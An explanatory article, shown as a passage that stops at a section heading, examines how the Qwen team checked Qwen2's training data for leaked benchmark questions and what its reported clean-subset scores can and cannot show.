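# The Qwen2 contamination analysis: what it measured and what it shows

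## How the Qwen team searched for test questions in its training data

Developers compare large language models by testing them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers or automatic checks. The comparison assumes that the models were not trained on those questions. Benchmark contamination breaks that assumption. It occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers from the benchmark, in whole or in part.

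Contamination was easier to avoid when one person prepared both the training and test examples for a task. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that these jobs are now separate. Developers assemble their own training data, largely from the web, and often keep it private, while other people write the benchmarks and post them online. A web crawler can pick up the posted questions, or the Wikipedia articles and other public sources they were based on. A company that sells access to a model may also store the test questions that evaluators send it and train on them later. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the developers of a family of open-source models, mentions another route, synthetic training data built from benchmark problems.

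A leaked question can raise a model's score without any gain in skill, because the model may recall the answer. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether this happened. Zhang's group gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI reported strong results on programming problems from the contest website Codeforces and said there was no contamination. An outside tester then found that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

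Leaked test questions do not always raise a model's score, though. A question may appear only once among trillions of words of training data, or appear without its answer. To defend a score, a developer therefore has to show how many questions leaked and how much they changed the score. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba tried to do both for its Qwen2 models.

Alibaba released Qwen2 in 2024 in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but kept the training data private. It trained most sizes on more than 7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Qwen team checked the training data for questions from nine benchmarks. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro contain multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short Python programs, and MultiPL-E adapts such tasks to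 other programming languages. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

The Qwen team searched twice for text shared between its training data and test questions, using different rules each time. While building the training data, it deleted text that resembled a test question. Afterwards, it looked for test questions that still shared text with the remaining data and scored its models again without those questions.

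### Deleting training text

The filter started with n-gram matching. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so two texts share a 13-gram if the same 13 tokens appear in a row in both. The team thought this was too crude by itself, so it added a condition based on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of tokens that appears in the same order in two texts, with gaps allowed. The LCS of "the cat sat on the mat" and "the black cat lay on a mat" is "the cat on mat", which has four tokens.

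The procedure ran as follows. The team stripped symbols and punctuation from the test questions and the training text, then split both into tokens. It deleted a training sequence s if there was some test sequence t that satisfied both of these conditions, where the bars mean length in tokens:

|LCS(s, t)| ≥ 13

|LCS(s, t)| ≥ 0.6 × min(|s|, |t|)

The 13-token minimum keeps very short chance matches from counting. The match must also cover at least 60 percent of the shorter text. A web page is usually longer than a test question, so the rule mostly deletes pages that contain at least 60 percent of a question's tokens in their original order.

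The team appears to have used the wrong term when explaining why it added the LCS condition. It wrote that n-gram matching risks many false negatives because mathematical and coding data are full of common expressions. A false negative is a leaked item that the rule missed. Common expressions instead cause false positives, in which the rule treats one program as a leak of another, unrelated program because they share a stock phrase. Such a match doesn't help the model with the question. An LCS condition can also reduce false negatives, since it tolerates an occasional changed word, but that benefit is unrelated to common expressions. The team probably meant "false positives", the term it used when discussing the results.

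It also did not define a training sequence. This matters because an LCS allows gaps of any size, so a long enough text contains most of the words of almost any question in the right order. The words "find", "the", "number" and "of" will turn up in that order in a 300-page book. If the team had applied the rule to whole books, it would have thrown away many that were unrelated to any test. Presumably it compared shorter passages, or computed the LCS only for texts that already shared an n-gram with a question.

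### Flagging test questions

For the later search, the team dropped the LCS condition and flagged every test question that shared even one 13-gram with the pre-training data, the trillions of tokens of text from which a model first learns, or the post-training data, the smaller collection that turns the raw model into a chat assistant. Qwen2's post-training data included more than 500,000 example instructions. The share of flagged questions ran from 0.7 percent on GSM8K to 75 percent on HumanEval, and the team considered most of the flags false positives. The unflagged questions in each benchmark formed its clean subset. The team then compared the scores of two chat models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on the full benchmarks and on the clean subsets.

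A text can pass the filter and still cause a flag, as in this invented example. Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Write a Python function that takes a list of integers and returns the second largest distinct value, or None when fewer than two distinct values exist." A tutorial in the training data has this exercise: "Write a Python function that takes a list of integers and returns the product of every odd entry. Loop over them, skip anything even, and multiply as you go." If each word counts as one token, the question has 26 tokens and the exercise has 29. Their first 13 tokens are identical, and their LCS is also 13 tokens long.

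| Test | Value here | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: length of LCS | 13 | at least 13 | met |
| Filter: LCS as a share of the shorter text | 13/26 = 0.5 | at least 0.6 | not met, so the exercise stays in the training data |
| Flag: shared 13-grams | 1 | at least 1 | met, so the question leaves the clean subset |

A model learns nothing from this exercise about finding second-largest values. The flag is a false positive.

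The filter can also delete text that the flagging rule would not flag. For example, a near-copy of the question might replace "integers" with "numbers" and "largest" with "highest". Its LCS with the original is 24 tokens out of 26, so the filter deletes it. But the longest unbroken run that the two texts share is only 11 tokens, which is too short for the flagging rule.

The filter ran before the search, so it limited the matches that the flagging rule could find. It should have removed every complete copy of a question with 13 or more tokens, because such a copy always meets both filter conditions. If a text shares a 13-gram with the test data and survived the filter, the LCS must be below 60 percent of the shorter text's length. The LCS is at least 13 tokens, so the shorter text must have at least 22. If the filter worked as described, covered all nine benchmarks and split text into tokens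 in the same way as the later search, every flag reflects a partial match between two texts of at least 22 tokens each. This makes the team's statements about false positives more believable but doesn't prove them, since half of a long question, or a few lines of its solution, can still be useful to a model.

A yes-or-no flag also doesn't show how much text matched. Zhang's group defines two finer measures. Jaccard overlap is the share of an item's n-grams that also occur in the training data. The invented question has 14 different 13-grams, of which one matches, so its Jaccard overlap is 1/14, or about 7 percent. Token overlap is the share of an item's tokens that are inside a matching n-gram. For the invented question, that is 13 of 26, or 50 percent. The group calls an item "dirty" only if its token overlap is 80 percent or more, a cutoff it adapted from Meta's work on Llama 2, so the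 invented question would fall well short. The Qwen team published only the yes-or-no measure.

Other developers have used the same low threshold. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks as training data, marked a book as contaminated if it shared any 13-gram with a test item, and described its counts as upper bounds on true leakage. They are upper bounds only for copied text, because the match can miss a paraphrased question.

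### The precedents at OpenAI

The method goes back to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a large corpus of translated training text, credits the GPT-3 family with making n-gram decontamination standard practice. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI filtered GPT-3's training data with 13-grams and, after training, looked for overlaps of 8 to 13 tokens. One match was enough in both cases, as in the Qwen team's flagging rule.

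OpenAI also had to deal with common expressions, so its GPT-3 filter ignored any 13-gram that occurred more than 10 times in the training data. Apple later filtered its own data in a similar way, exempting n-grams that occurred at least 1,000 times. But a test question that hundreds of websites have copied can also be exempted as a common expression, even though a model is more likely to have memorized it than an obscure question. The Qwen team's 60 percent condition avoids this problem because a full copy of a question meets it no matter how many other copies exist.

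More recent filters weight matches differently or have a language model judge them. The K2-Horizon developers gave rare n-grams more weight than common ones. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) selected pairs of training texts and test questions that shared many 8- or 13-grams or had similar meanings, then had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether the training text contaminated the question.

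The Qwen team cited OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as the example it followed for the flagging step. OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training text, then picked three random 50-character strings from each question, or used the whole question if it was shorter. If any of these strings appeared in the pre-training data, OpenAI discarded the question and scored GPT-4 again on the rest.

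The Qwen team kept OpenAI's discarding and rescoring but changed the matching, which makes a large difference for partial overlaps. The invented question above has 124 characters without its spaces, and the tutorial shares the first 57. A 50-character string can start in 75 places, and only 8 of those keep it inside the shared stretch, so OpenAI's three random draws would hit at least one of the 8 about 29 percent of the time. The Qwen rule would certainly flag the question, because the team compared every 13-gram. Both methods would flag a complete copy. The Qwen team should therefore flag more questions than OpenAI would on the same data, and most of the extra ones will be partial matches. The Qwen team also searched more than pre-training data, which was all that OpenAI compared with its tests.

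### How the figures came to be public

The Qwen team first published its report on Qwen2 in July 2024 and added the contamination analysis in a later update, after a request from Zhang's group at Stanford University. The group was surveying what developers disclose about overlap between their training data and their tests. It chose one leading model from each of 30 developers, read the published documents, searched them for words such as "contamination" and "overlap", and wrote to every developer whose disclosure it found insufficient. It gave them until September 1, 2024 to supply more, so the update probably dates from around then.

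The survey appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 and credited 9 of the 30 models with adequate disclosure. Four of them qualified because their developers had released the training data. The other five were Alibaba's Qwen2, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Apple Intelligence and Writer's Palmyra. Alibaba, Apple and Writer had each supplied new information at the group's request.

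Zhang's group gave the credit for openness. It required developers to report a figure for the overlap and describe their method clearly, but stated that it did not evaluate the methods themselves. The group had written a script that developers could run on their private data. Writer used it on 27 test sets and found some overlap in 13, but Alibaba used its own procedure. Meta used a different one for Llama 3.1, looking for 8-grams and setting a separate threshold for each benchmark, so the percentages for Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 aren't directly comparable. Alibaba has not released the training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat its search.

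### The benchmarks outside the check, and the next report

The team scored its chat models on 15 public benchmarks and checked nine of them for contamination. (Zhang's group counted 14 and eight because it left out MMLU-Pro.) The six unchecked benchmarks are TheoremQA, LiveCodeBench, MT-Bench, MixEval, Arena-Hard and AlignBench. The omission matters little for LiveCodeBench, which uses recent contest problems that have had less time to spread. It also matters little for MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlignBench, because they mostly contain open-ended tasks that another model grades, so there is usually no single answer to memorise. A check of TheoremQA would have been useful because its university-level problems have fixed answers.

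The gap is wider for the base models, the versions before chat training. The team scored these on several other public tests that it left out of the analysis, including HellaSwag, Winogrande, ARC-C and TruthfulQA. It also left out C-Eval and CMMLU, two collections of Chinese exam questions on which the 72-billion-parameter base model beat Meta's Llama-3-70B by more than 20 points. Training on far more Chinese text could easily produce such a lead without leaked questions, but leaked questions could also add to it.

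The Qwen team kept the filter for Qwen2.5. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same two LCS conditions and thresholds (13 tokens and 60 percent), which the team applied to both pre-training and post-training data. The report presents these conditions as the whole criterion, which suggests that the Qwen2 filter did not separately require a shared n-gram either. The passage on the filter does not give the percentage of questions flagged or scores on the clean subsets. New figures would have been useful because the pre-training data had grown from 7 to 18 trillion tokens and now included synthetic text that Qwen2 models had helped to write. A Qwen2 model that had memorised a test question could have produced a reworded version that shared too little text with the original for the filter to catch.

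## The reported figures and what can be calculated from them

The Qwen team reported its results in one table, with a row for each of the nine benchmarks. The scores below are the team's, in percent, and the benchmarks are sorted by the share of questions flagged. Each change is the clean-subset score minus the full-set score, so it should be negative if leaked questions had helped a model. The full-set score minus the clean-subset score is called the estimated performance gain.

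| Benchmark | Flagged | 72B, clean subset | 72B, full set | Change | 7B, clean subset | 7B, full set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.7% | 92.8 | 93.2 | −0.4 | 85.6 | 85.7 | −0.1 |
| IFEval | 0.9% | 77.4 | 77.6 | −0.2 | 53.7 | 54.7 | −1.0 |
| GPQA | 1.0% | 41.8 | 42.4 | −0.6 | 34.1 | 34.3 | −0.2 |
| MMLU | 11.2% | 83.2 | 82.3 | +0.9 | 71.3 | 70.5 | +0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.6% | 65.6 | 64.4 | +1.2 | 46.5 | 44.1 | +2.4 |
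| MBPP | 29.6% | 79.7 | 80.2 | −0.5 | 69.0 | 67.2 | +1.8 |
| MATH | 31.7% | 74.6 | 69.0 | +5.6 | 57.6 | 52.9 | +4.7 |
| MultiPL-E | 37.7% | 69.2 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 58.9 | 59.1 | −0.2 |
| HumanEval | 75.0% | 87.0 | 86.0 | +1.0 | 87.8 | 79.9 | +7.9 |

(At least one machine-readable copy of the table lacks the minus signs for the 72B model on GPQA and MBPP, but the scores show that both fell.)

The team checked whether scores dropped significantly when the flagged questions were removed. It found no such drop, reported consistent performance across the two versions, and concluded that contamination does not significantly affect the models' scores. It judged most of the flags to be false positives, caused by formulas and code snippets too common to give a model any real advantage. It did not say how many flags it had inspected, and it gave no examples.

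The coding rows partly support this reading. MultiPL-E keeps much of the English wording of the Python problems it adapts, but its share of flagged questions is half that of HumanEval. Many of the HumanEval matches therefore probably involve Python code rather than the task description. Both stock Python phrases and copied Python solutions would produce that pattern.

"Consistent" is a fair description of most of the table, since 12 of the 18 changes are no larger than one point. The other six are all increases, and the biggest are on MATH (5.6 and 4.7 points) and on HumanEval for the 7B model (7.9 points). If a model had memorised leaked answers, removing those questions should lower its score. Leakage therefore doesn't explain a rise of five points, and the flagged questions must differ from the rest in some other way.

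### Scores on the flagged questions

The team did not publish the models' scores on the flagged questions alone, but simple arithmetic recovers them. If p is the share of questions flagged, the full-set score is a weighted average:

full = (1 − p) × clean + p × flagged

Rearranging gives:

flagged = (full − (1 − p) × clean) / p

For the 72B model on MATH, the flagged score is (69.0 − 0.683 × 74.6) / 0.317, or about 56.9 percent. The table below shows the same calculation for the six benchmarks with more than 10 percent of their questions flagged. Its last column multiplies the 72B model's flagged score by p, which gives the number of points the flagged questions contribute to the full score. Leaks among those questions could have added at most that many points, and only if the model would otherwise have failed them all.

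| Benchmark | 72B, clean | 72B, flagged | 7B, clean | 7B, flagged | Most that leaks could add to the 72B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.2 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 64.2 | 8 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.6 | 55.3 | 46.5 | 25.8 | 6 points |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 77.3 | 64 points |
| MBPP | 79.7 | 81.4 | 69.0 | 62.9 | 24 points |
| MultiPL-E | 69.2 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 26 points |
| MATH | 74.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 | 42.8 | 18 points |

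Because the team rounded its figures, the recovered scores could be off by about 0.3 points on MATH and 0.9 on MMLU. The formula also assumes that a score is the share of all questions answered correctly, but MultiPL-E scores are averages over several languages, so that row is approximate.

The 72B model did 17.7 points worse on the flagged MATH problems than on the others. The standard MATH test has 5,000 problems, of which about 1,585 would be flagged. With that many problems, chance can't explain a gap that wide, so the flagged problems are harder.

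The matching rule may flag hard problems more often than easy ones. A text of n tokens contains n − 12 stretches of 13 tokens, so a 20-token problem has 8 chances to match something in the training data and an 80-token problem has 68. Longer problems are therefore more likely to be flagged, and they are probably harder on average. Some MATH problems also include code for drawing a diagram, and the team blamed stock lines of code for false positives. Every MATH problem has a difficulty rating from one to five, so the team could have tested for this. Comparing flagged and clean problems with the same rating would have removed much of the imbalance in difficulty.

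### How difficulty can hide a leak

Once the two groups differ in difficulty, the published change no longer reveals whether leaks helped. Let u be the score that the model would have had on the flagged questions if none had leaked. Then:

full − clean = p × [(u − clean) + (flagged − u)]

The term (u − clean) is the difference in difficulty between the groups, and (flagged − u) is the help that the model got from leaks. The team measured only their sum. Nobody knows u, and many different values fit the same table. For the 72B model on MATH:

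| Score on flagged problems without leaks (u) | Help from leaks on those problems | Inflation of the full score | Full score without leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.9 | none | none | 69.0 |
| 45.0 | 11.9 points | 3.8 points | 65.2 |
| 30.0 | 26.9 points | 8.5 points | 60.5 |

The team would have reported the same figures it did in all three cases: 69.0 on the full set, 74.6 on the clean subset, and an increase of 5.6. There is no particular reason to think the third case is true, but the comparison cannot rule it out.

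*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, had already used the same kind of comparison and warned that the clean subset might not be drawn from the same distribution as the full benchmark. If the clean subset were easier, its higher score could hide the effect of memorisation on the full benchmark score. OpenAI thought this unlikely because so many of the score changes were close to zero, which would require the two effects to cancel repeatedly by coincidence.

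That argument is weaker for Qwen2. Six of the 12 small changes are on GPQA, GSM8K and IFEval, where the team removed so few questions that the score could hardly have changed. On MATH, the difference in difficulty is large enough to hide the effect of a substantial leak, with no coincidence needed.

OpenAI also found that the choice of questions had caused a false alarm in one case. One of its tests asked GPT-3 to reverse or unscramble words, and the overlap search flagged trivial items such as "kayak = kayak". Removing them made the test harder, so the score fell even though the model had not memorised any answers.

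Possible score inflation from leaked test questions matters most when models have similar scores. On MATH, Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 69.0 and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 50.4, so Qwen2 would still be well ahead if its score were inflated by 8.5 points. On MMLU, they scored 82.3 and 82.0. If leaks raised Qwen2's score on the flagged MMLU questions by 2.7 points, that would account for its entire 0.3-point lead, assuming leaks did not raise Llama's score.

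### Very small and very large shares of flagged questions

The comparison is most informative for GSM8K, GPQA and IFEval. In GSM8K, 0.7 percent of the 1,319 questions is about nine. Even if the model had memorised all nine and would otherwise have got every one wrong, its full score would be only 0.7 points too high. The corresponding limits are 0.9 points for IFEval and 1.0 for GPQA. Differences in difficulty don't affect these limits.

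These limits depend on the rule having caught every leak. If the training data contained reworded GSM8K problems, the rule would have left the matching test problems in the clean subset, where they would inflate the clean score as well. The limits are also too loose to settle the closest rankings, where the 72B model led Llama-3-70B-Instruct by 0.2 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on IFEval.

HumanEval has the opposite problem. It contains 164 problems, and removing 75 percent of them leaves 41. The 7B model's clean score of 87.8 percent is 36 right out of 41, so a single problem is worth 2.4 points. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error, roughly how far a score would typically move if the benchmark had a different random set of similar questions. For a score s (as a fraction) on n questions, it is:

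√(s × (1 − s) / n)

With s = 0.878 and n = 41, the standard error is 5.1 points. A 95 percent confidence interval normally extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, but that tends to be too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that with 100 questions, such intervals contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 36 correct answers out of 41 runs from about 74 to 95 percent. The full-set score of 79.9 is inside that interval, so the 7.9-point increase, the largest in the table, could be chance.

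*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. The Qwen team gave neither, so readers can't tell from the reported figures that the HumanEval score of 87.8 is based on 41 questions and the MMLU score of 71.3 on thousands.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-3. Its search flagged more than 90 percent of the items in three reading-comprehension tests, which left too few unflagged items to compare. OpenAI instead read a sample of the matches and found that in every case the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. The Qwen team could have done this for HumanEval, which had only 123 flagged problems.

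### Signs that the scores come from separate runs

The formula for the flagged score assumes that the Qwen team scored one set of answers twice, once with the flagged questions and once without them. Some rows are impossible under that assumption. The team did not publish the checks that follow, which are calculated from its figures and the sizes of the test sets.

For the 72B model on GSM8K, the formula gives a flagged score of about 150 percent, and rounding does not explain this. A full score of 93.2 percent means 1,229 right answers out of 1,319, and a clean score of 92.8 percent means 1,216 out of 1,310. The model would have needed 13 right answers on nine flagged questions. The 7B model's IFEval row has the same problem. Its full and clean scores correspond to 296 right out of 541 and 288 out of 536, which would require eight right answers on five flagged questions.

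The 72B model's GPQA scores imply 101.8 percent accuracy on the flagged questions, but here rounding is enough to explain the impossible figure. If the team used the 198-question Diamond subset, the scores fit 84 correct answers out of all 198 questions and 82 out of the 196 unflagged ones, which means the model answered both flagged questions correctly.

The 72B model's reported score of 87.0 percent on the 41 remaining HumanEval problems doesn't match any whole number of correct answers, because 35 would give 85.4 percent and 36 would give 87.8 percent. The figure could be an average over three runs, or it may be a typing error.

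The most likely explanation for the impossible rows is that the team reran the models on the clean subsets and compared the new scores with old full-set scores. It already had these scores when it added the contamination analysis, and 17 of the 18 full-set scores in the contamination table match the main results. The exception is the 7B model's GPQA score, which is 34.3 in the contamination table and 25.3 in the main results. This nine-point difference is much larger than either change reported for GPQA, and the team does not explain it in the contamination section.

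Two runs of the same model rarely give identical answers. Many evaluators use greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step. This should in theory always produce the same text, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the output can change with the number of questions processed together, the number of graphics processors or their version.

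The resulting noise is about the right size to explain the GSM8K row. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered GSM8K questions and paraphrases of them twice under identical settings, and between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of outcomes changed, about equally in each direction. At 2 percent, 26 of the 1,310 clean questions would change. If each change were as likely to help as to hurt, the number of right answers would typically shift by about five (the square root of 26). A net shift of four is enough to make the 72B row possible.

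Other setups are noisier. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports scores from 61.0 to 64.3 percent for one prompt on the same kind of GSM8K test, in runs under varying server load. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer each question 50 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The best and worst runs were 1.3 points apart on MMLU-Pro, 2.3 on GSM8K and 5.9 on IFEval. If the scores followed a bell curve, two runs picked at random would typically differ by about 0.4, 0.7 and 1.9 points, respectively.

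If the Qwen team did compare separate runs, many of the small changes it reported are no bigger than the noise, including the one-point fall on IFEval, the largest fall in the table. The noise also distorts the recovered flagged scores, especially when the flagged share is small. An error of one point in the clean score shifts the flagged score by 2.2 points on MATH but 7.6 on MMLU-Pro. The 17.7-point gap on MATH is large enough to remain despite this noise.

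### The smaller model as a control

OpenAI partly addressed the difficulty problem by comparing GPT-3 with a smaller model. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, OpenAI's search flagged 29 percent of the questions, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean subset. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. OpenAI therefore suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier, but it could not prove this and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

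The Qwen2 table allows a rough version of the same check, since the 7B model is about a tenth the size of the 72B model. If the larger model had memorised more of the flagged questions, it should do relatively better on them. But on MATH, the 72B model scored 17.7 points lower on flagged problems than on clean ones, a larger gap than the 7B model's 14.8 points. This is mild evidence against a large leak on MATH.

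The MMLU-Pro results suggest the opposite. The gap was 10.3 points for the 72B model and 20.7 for the 7B model, as would be expected if the larger model had memorised more. But this difference would disappear if the 7B model's clean score were 1.2 points too high. That would be a large error for ordinary run-to-run noise on this benchmark, but a change in the test settings could easily cause it. Alternatively, the flagged questions may be of a kind that small models find especially hard.

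A control model's scores can be misleading for that last reason even when it has seen none of the test data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) tried the approach on a test of brain-tumour scans in which 460 of 1,600 images had leaked. Neither of its two control models had been trained on any of the image collections involved. One scored 3.5 points higher on the leaked images than on the clean ones, and the other scored 10.1 points lower. The attempt failed because these results didn't establish which group was easier. The 7B Qwen2 model is an even weaker control because it may have been trained on the same leaked questions.

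*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tests models on each question in its original wording and again as a paraphrase, which avoids comparing different groups of questions. A model that has the skill being tested should do equally well on both versions, while one that memorised the published text should do better on the original. The paraphrase has to be as hard as the original, but that is far easier to achieve than making two different sets of questions equally hard.

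## What studies with access to training data found about text matching

The Qwen team's comparison can reveal a leak only if the 13-gram rule flags the questions whose presence in the training data helped the model and doesn't flag most of the others. Researchers can test such a rule when they have both a model and its training data. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) tested four matching rules this way in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. The group, most of whom had worked at Meta, searched the training data of Meta's four original Llama models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, and of three models from Pythia, an open research family. Their 13 benchmarks included MMLU, HumanEval, MBPP, GSM8K and MATH, all of which the Qwen team also checked.

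### Four ways to score a match

Each rule gives a test question a contamination score between 0 and 1, and the researchers flag the question if the score is above a threshold. N-gram match is the share of a question's n-grams that match, and corresponds to Zhang's Jaccard overlap. Token match is the share of its tokens that match, and corresponds to Zhang's token overlap. Token-extend works like token match but can allow a few substituted tokens. Longest match, which the researchers invented, counts only the tokens in the longest single match.

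The table applies these rules, with n set to 8, to two invented questions of 100 tokens each. The first shares four 15-token phrases with four unrelated documents. The second shares one 60-token passage with a single document, which looks much more like a leak.

| Rule | Four 15-token matches | One 60-token match |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram match | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Token match | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Token-extend, no substitutions | 0.60 | 0.60 |
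| Longest match | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Qwen rule (any shared 13-gram) | flagged | flagged |

Singh's group calculated the estimated performance gain at many thresholds and picked the one with the highest z-score:

z = estimated performance gain / (σ / √N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on the full benchmark, and N is the number of questions in the clean subset. The division penalises thresholds that leave few clean questions.

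On almost every benchmark, n-grams longer than 8 tokens missed questions that affected the estimated gain from contamination. In PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9 percent of the questions had some match at n = 8 but only 33.8 percent at n = 10. The estimated gain for the largest Llama model peaked at about 4 points with the longer n-grams and was clearly higher with 8. By this standard, the Qwen team's 13-grams are too long. Shorter n-grams alone wouldn't have fixed its analysis, though, because they would have flagged even more of HumanEval, where the 13-gram rule left only 41 problems unflagged.

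The second problem is the lack of a threshold. Math word problems contain many fragments, such as "a mosaic with chips of", that match something in the training data by chance. If one match is enough to flag a question, these questions are grouped with any that really leaked, and the estimated gain shrinks or turns negative. The Qwen team's rule flags a question on one match, and its estimated gain on MATH was −5.6 points for the 72B model. Chance matches of 13 tokens are rarer than chance matches of 8, so the effect may be smaller than in Singh's plots.

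Longest match was the only rule that found significant gains on GSM8K, MBPP and MATH, and it found them only for Llama models. For the largest Llama model, the best rule for each benchmark gave estimated gains of 18 points on HumanEval and at least 10 on MMLU. The largest gain in the Qwen2 table is one point. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had concluded that either its search overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. Singh's results suggest another possibility, that a search can miss real leaks while flagging many false ones.

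Meta used a version of this approach for Llama 3.1. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it used token match for its 8-gram search and set each benchmark's threshold where the estimated gain was largest. On MATH, low thresholds flagged many questions, but Meta found no gain. On HumanEval, MBPP, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the search flagged so much that Meta could not estimate the gain well. The Qwen team published figures for all four of these benchmarks.

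### How far to trust the larger gains

Singh's estimates are correlations, so differences in question difficulty can distort them, as in the Qwen2 table, but probably in the opposite direction. Longest match divides the length of the match by the length of the question, so a 10-token match scores 0.2 in a 50-token question and 0.05 in a 200-token question. At a threshold of 0.1, about what the group used for HumanEval, only the short question counts as contaminated. If short questions are easier, the flagged set will seem to have benefited from leaks even if it didn't. The Qwen rule tends to flag long questions. Singh's group acknowledged that trying many rules could favour one that picks out easy questions, but thought such a rule was unlikely to work across benchmarks. However, a rule that favours short questions might pick out easy ones across benchmarks.

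Picking the best threshold also inflates the estimates, since the highest of many noisy numbers is usually too high. A z-score of about 2 is the usual cutoff for a single test, but dozens of attempts make it easier to reach by chance. Where longest match found significant gains, the average z-score was 2.3 on MBPP, 2.6 on HumanEval, 3.0 on MATH and 3.4 on GSM8K. This is fairly weak evidence on the coding and math benchmarks that matter most for Qwen2. The average on MMLU was 7.3, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

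One of the group's examples shows that a few matching words can count as a leak. A GSM8K problem asks how many wheels are left over after someone assembles 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The closest training text contained the phrase "cars and 73 motorcycles" with a different number of cars. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones didn't, and the group thought the match was probably a true positive. But larger models solve more math problems anyway, and the phrase does not contain the answer.

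Some of the results support the Qwen team. The search flagged up to half of COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, but no model showed a gain. Under the loosest settings, it flagged up to about 90 percent of some math and coding benchmarks for Pythia, again with no significant gain. The method treats all these matches as false positives, although the Pythia models may have been too weak to benefit from real leaks. The group also studied only base models, whereas the Qwen team scored chat models.

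### Reworded questions

All of these rules need some run of identical tokens. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how easily a leak can avoid that. They had a language model reword test questions and then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama on the results (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset). A 10-gram check caught none of the reworded MMLU and HumanEval questions they tried it on. The models with 13 billion parameters improved enormously:

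| Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

This was a worst case, because the models were trained on little except the test, with 16 passes over it for MMLU. But the reworded questions are useful for checking the Qwen team's two rules. One of them is a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. The two versions never share more than four words in a row, so the 13-gram rule could not flag the question. The filter comes much closer but still misses it. It requires the words that appear in the same order in both versions to make up 60 percent of the shorter one, and here they make up 58 percent, or 30 of 52 words (counting each word as one token and ignoring capitals).

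Neither rule catches very short questions, however closely the texts match. Yang's group found that the MATH test includes a question about how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and that the official MATH training set contains the same question in slightly different words. Both versions have fewer than 13 tokens. The group found reworded versions of 79 of the 5,000 MATH test problems in that training set, and of 769 in MathInstruct, a public collection of math training examples.

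The *K2-Horizon* team acknowledged in 2026 that its filter, which searches for 8-grams, cannot find paraphrased or translated test questions.

In *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues measured how many near-copies of benchmark questions an exact search misses. They adapted a procedure from *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which checks 50-character stretches of a question, one starting at each new word, and calls the question dirty if at least 80 percent of them occur in the training text. Yoneda's group used 10-token stretches and also accepted close matches, with similar words substituted or small words added or dropped. They searched 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web pages for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching marked 338 questions as dirty, and the looser search added 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real contamination.

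That is a small increase, but the search compares texts word by word and can't match "U.S." with "United States", so it would miss most thorough rewordings. Eleven of the 29 cases differed from the test question mainly in their numbers. For example, a MATH problem begins "The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11" and asks for the larger number. A web page had the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by a solution. The longest run of words the two texts share is six, far too short to meet the Qwen team's flagging rule. But they share 16 words in the same order, which is at least 80 percent of the shorter text, so the Qwen filter would have deleted the passage.

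### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

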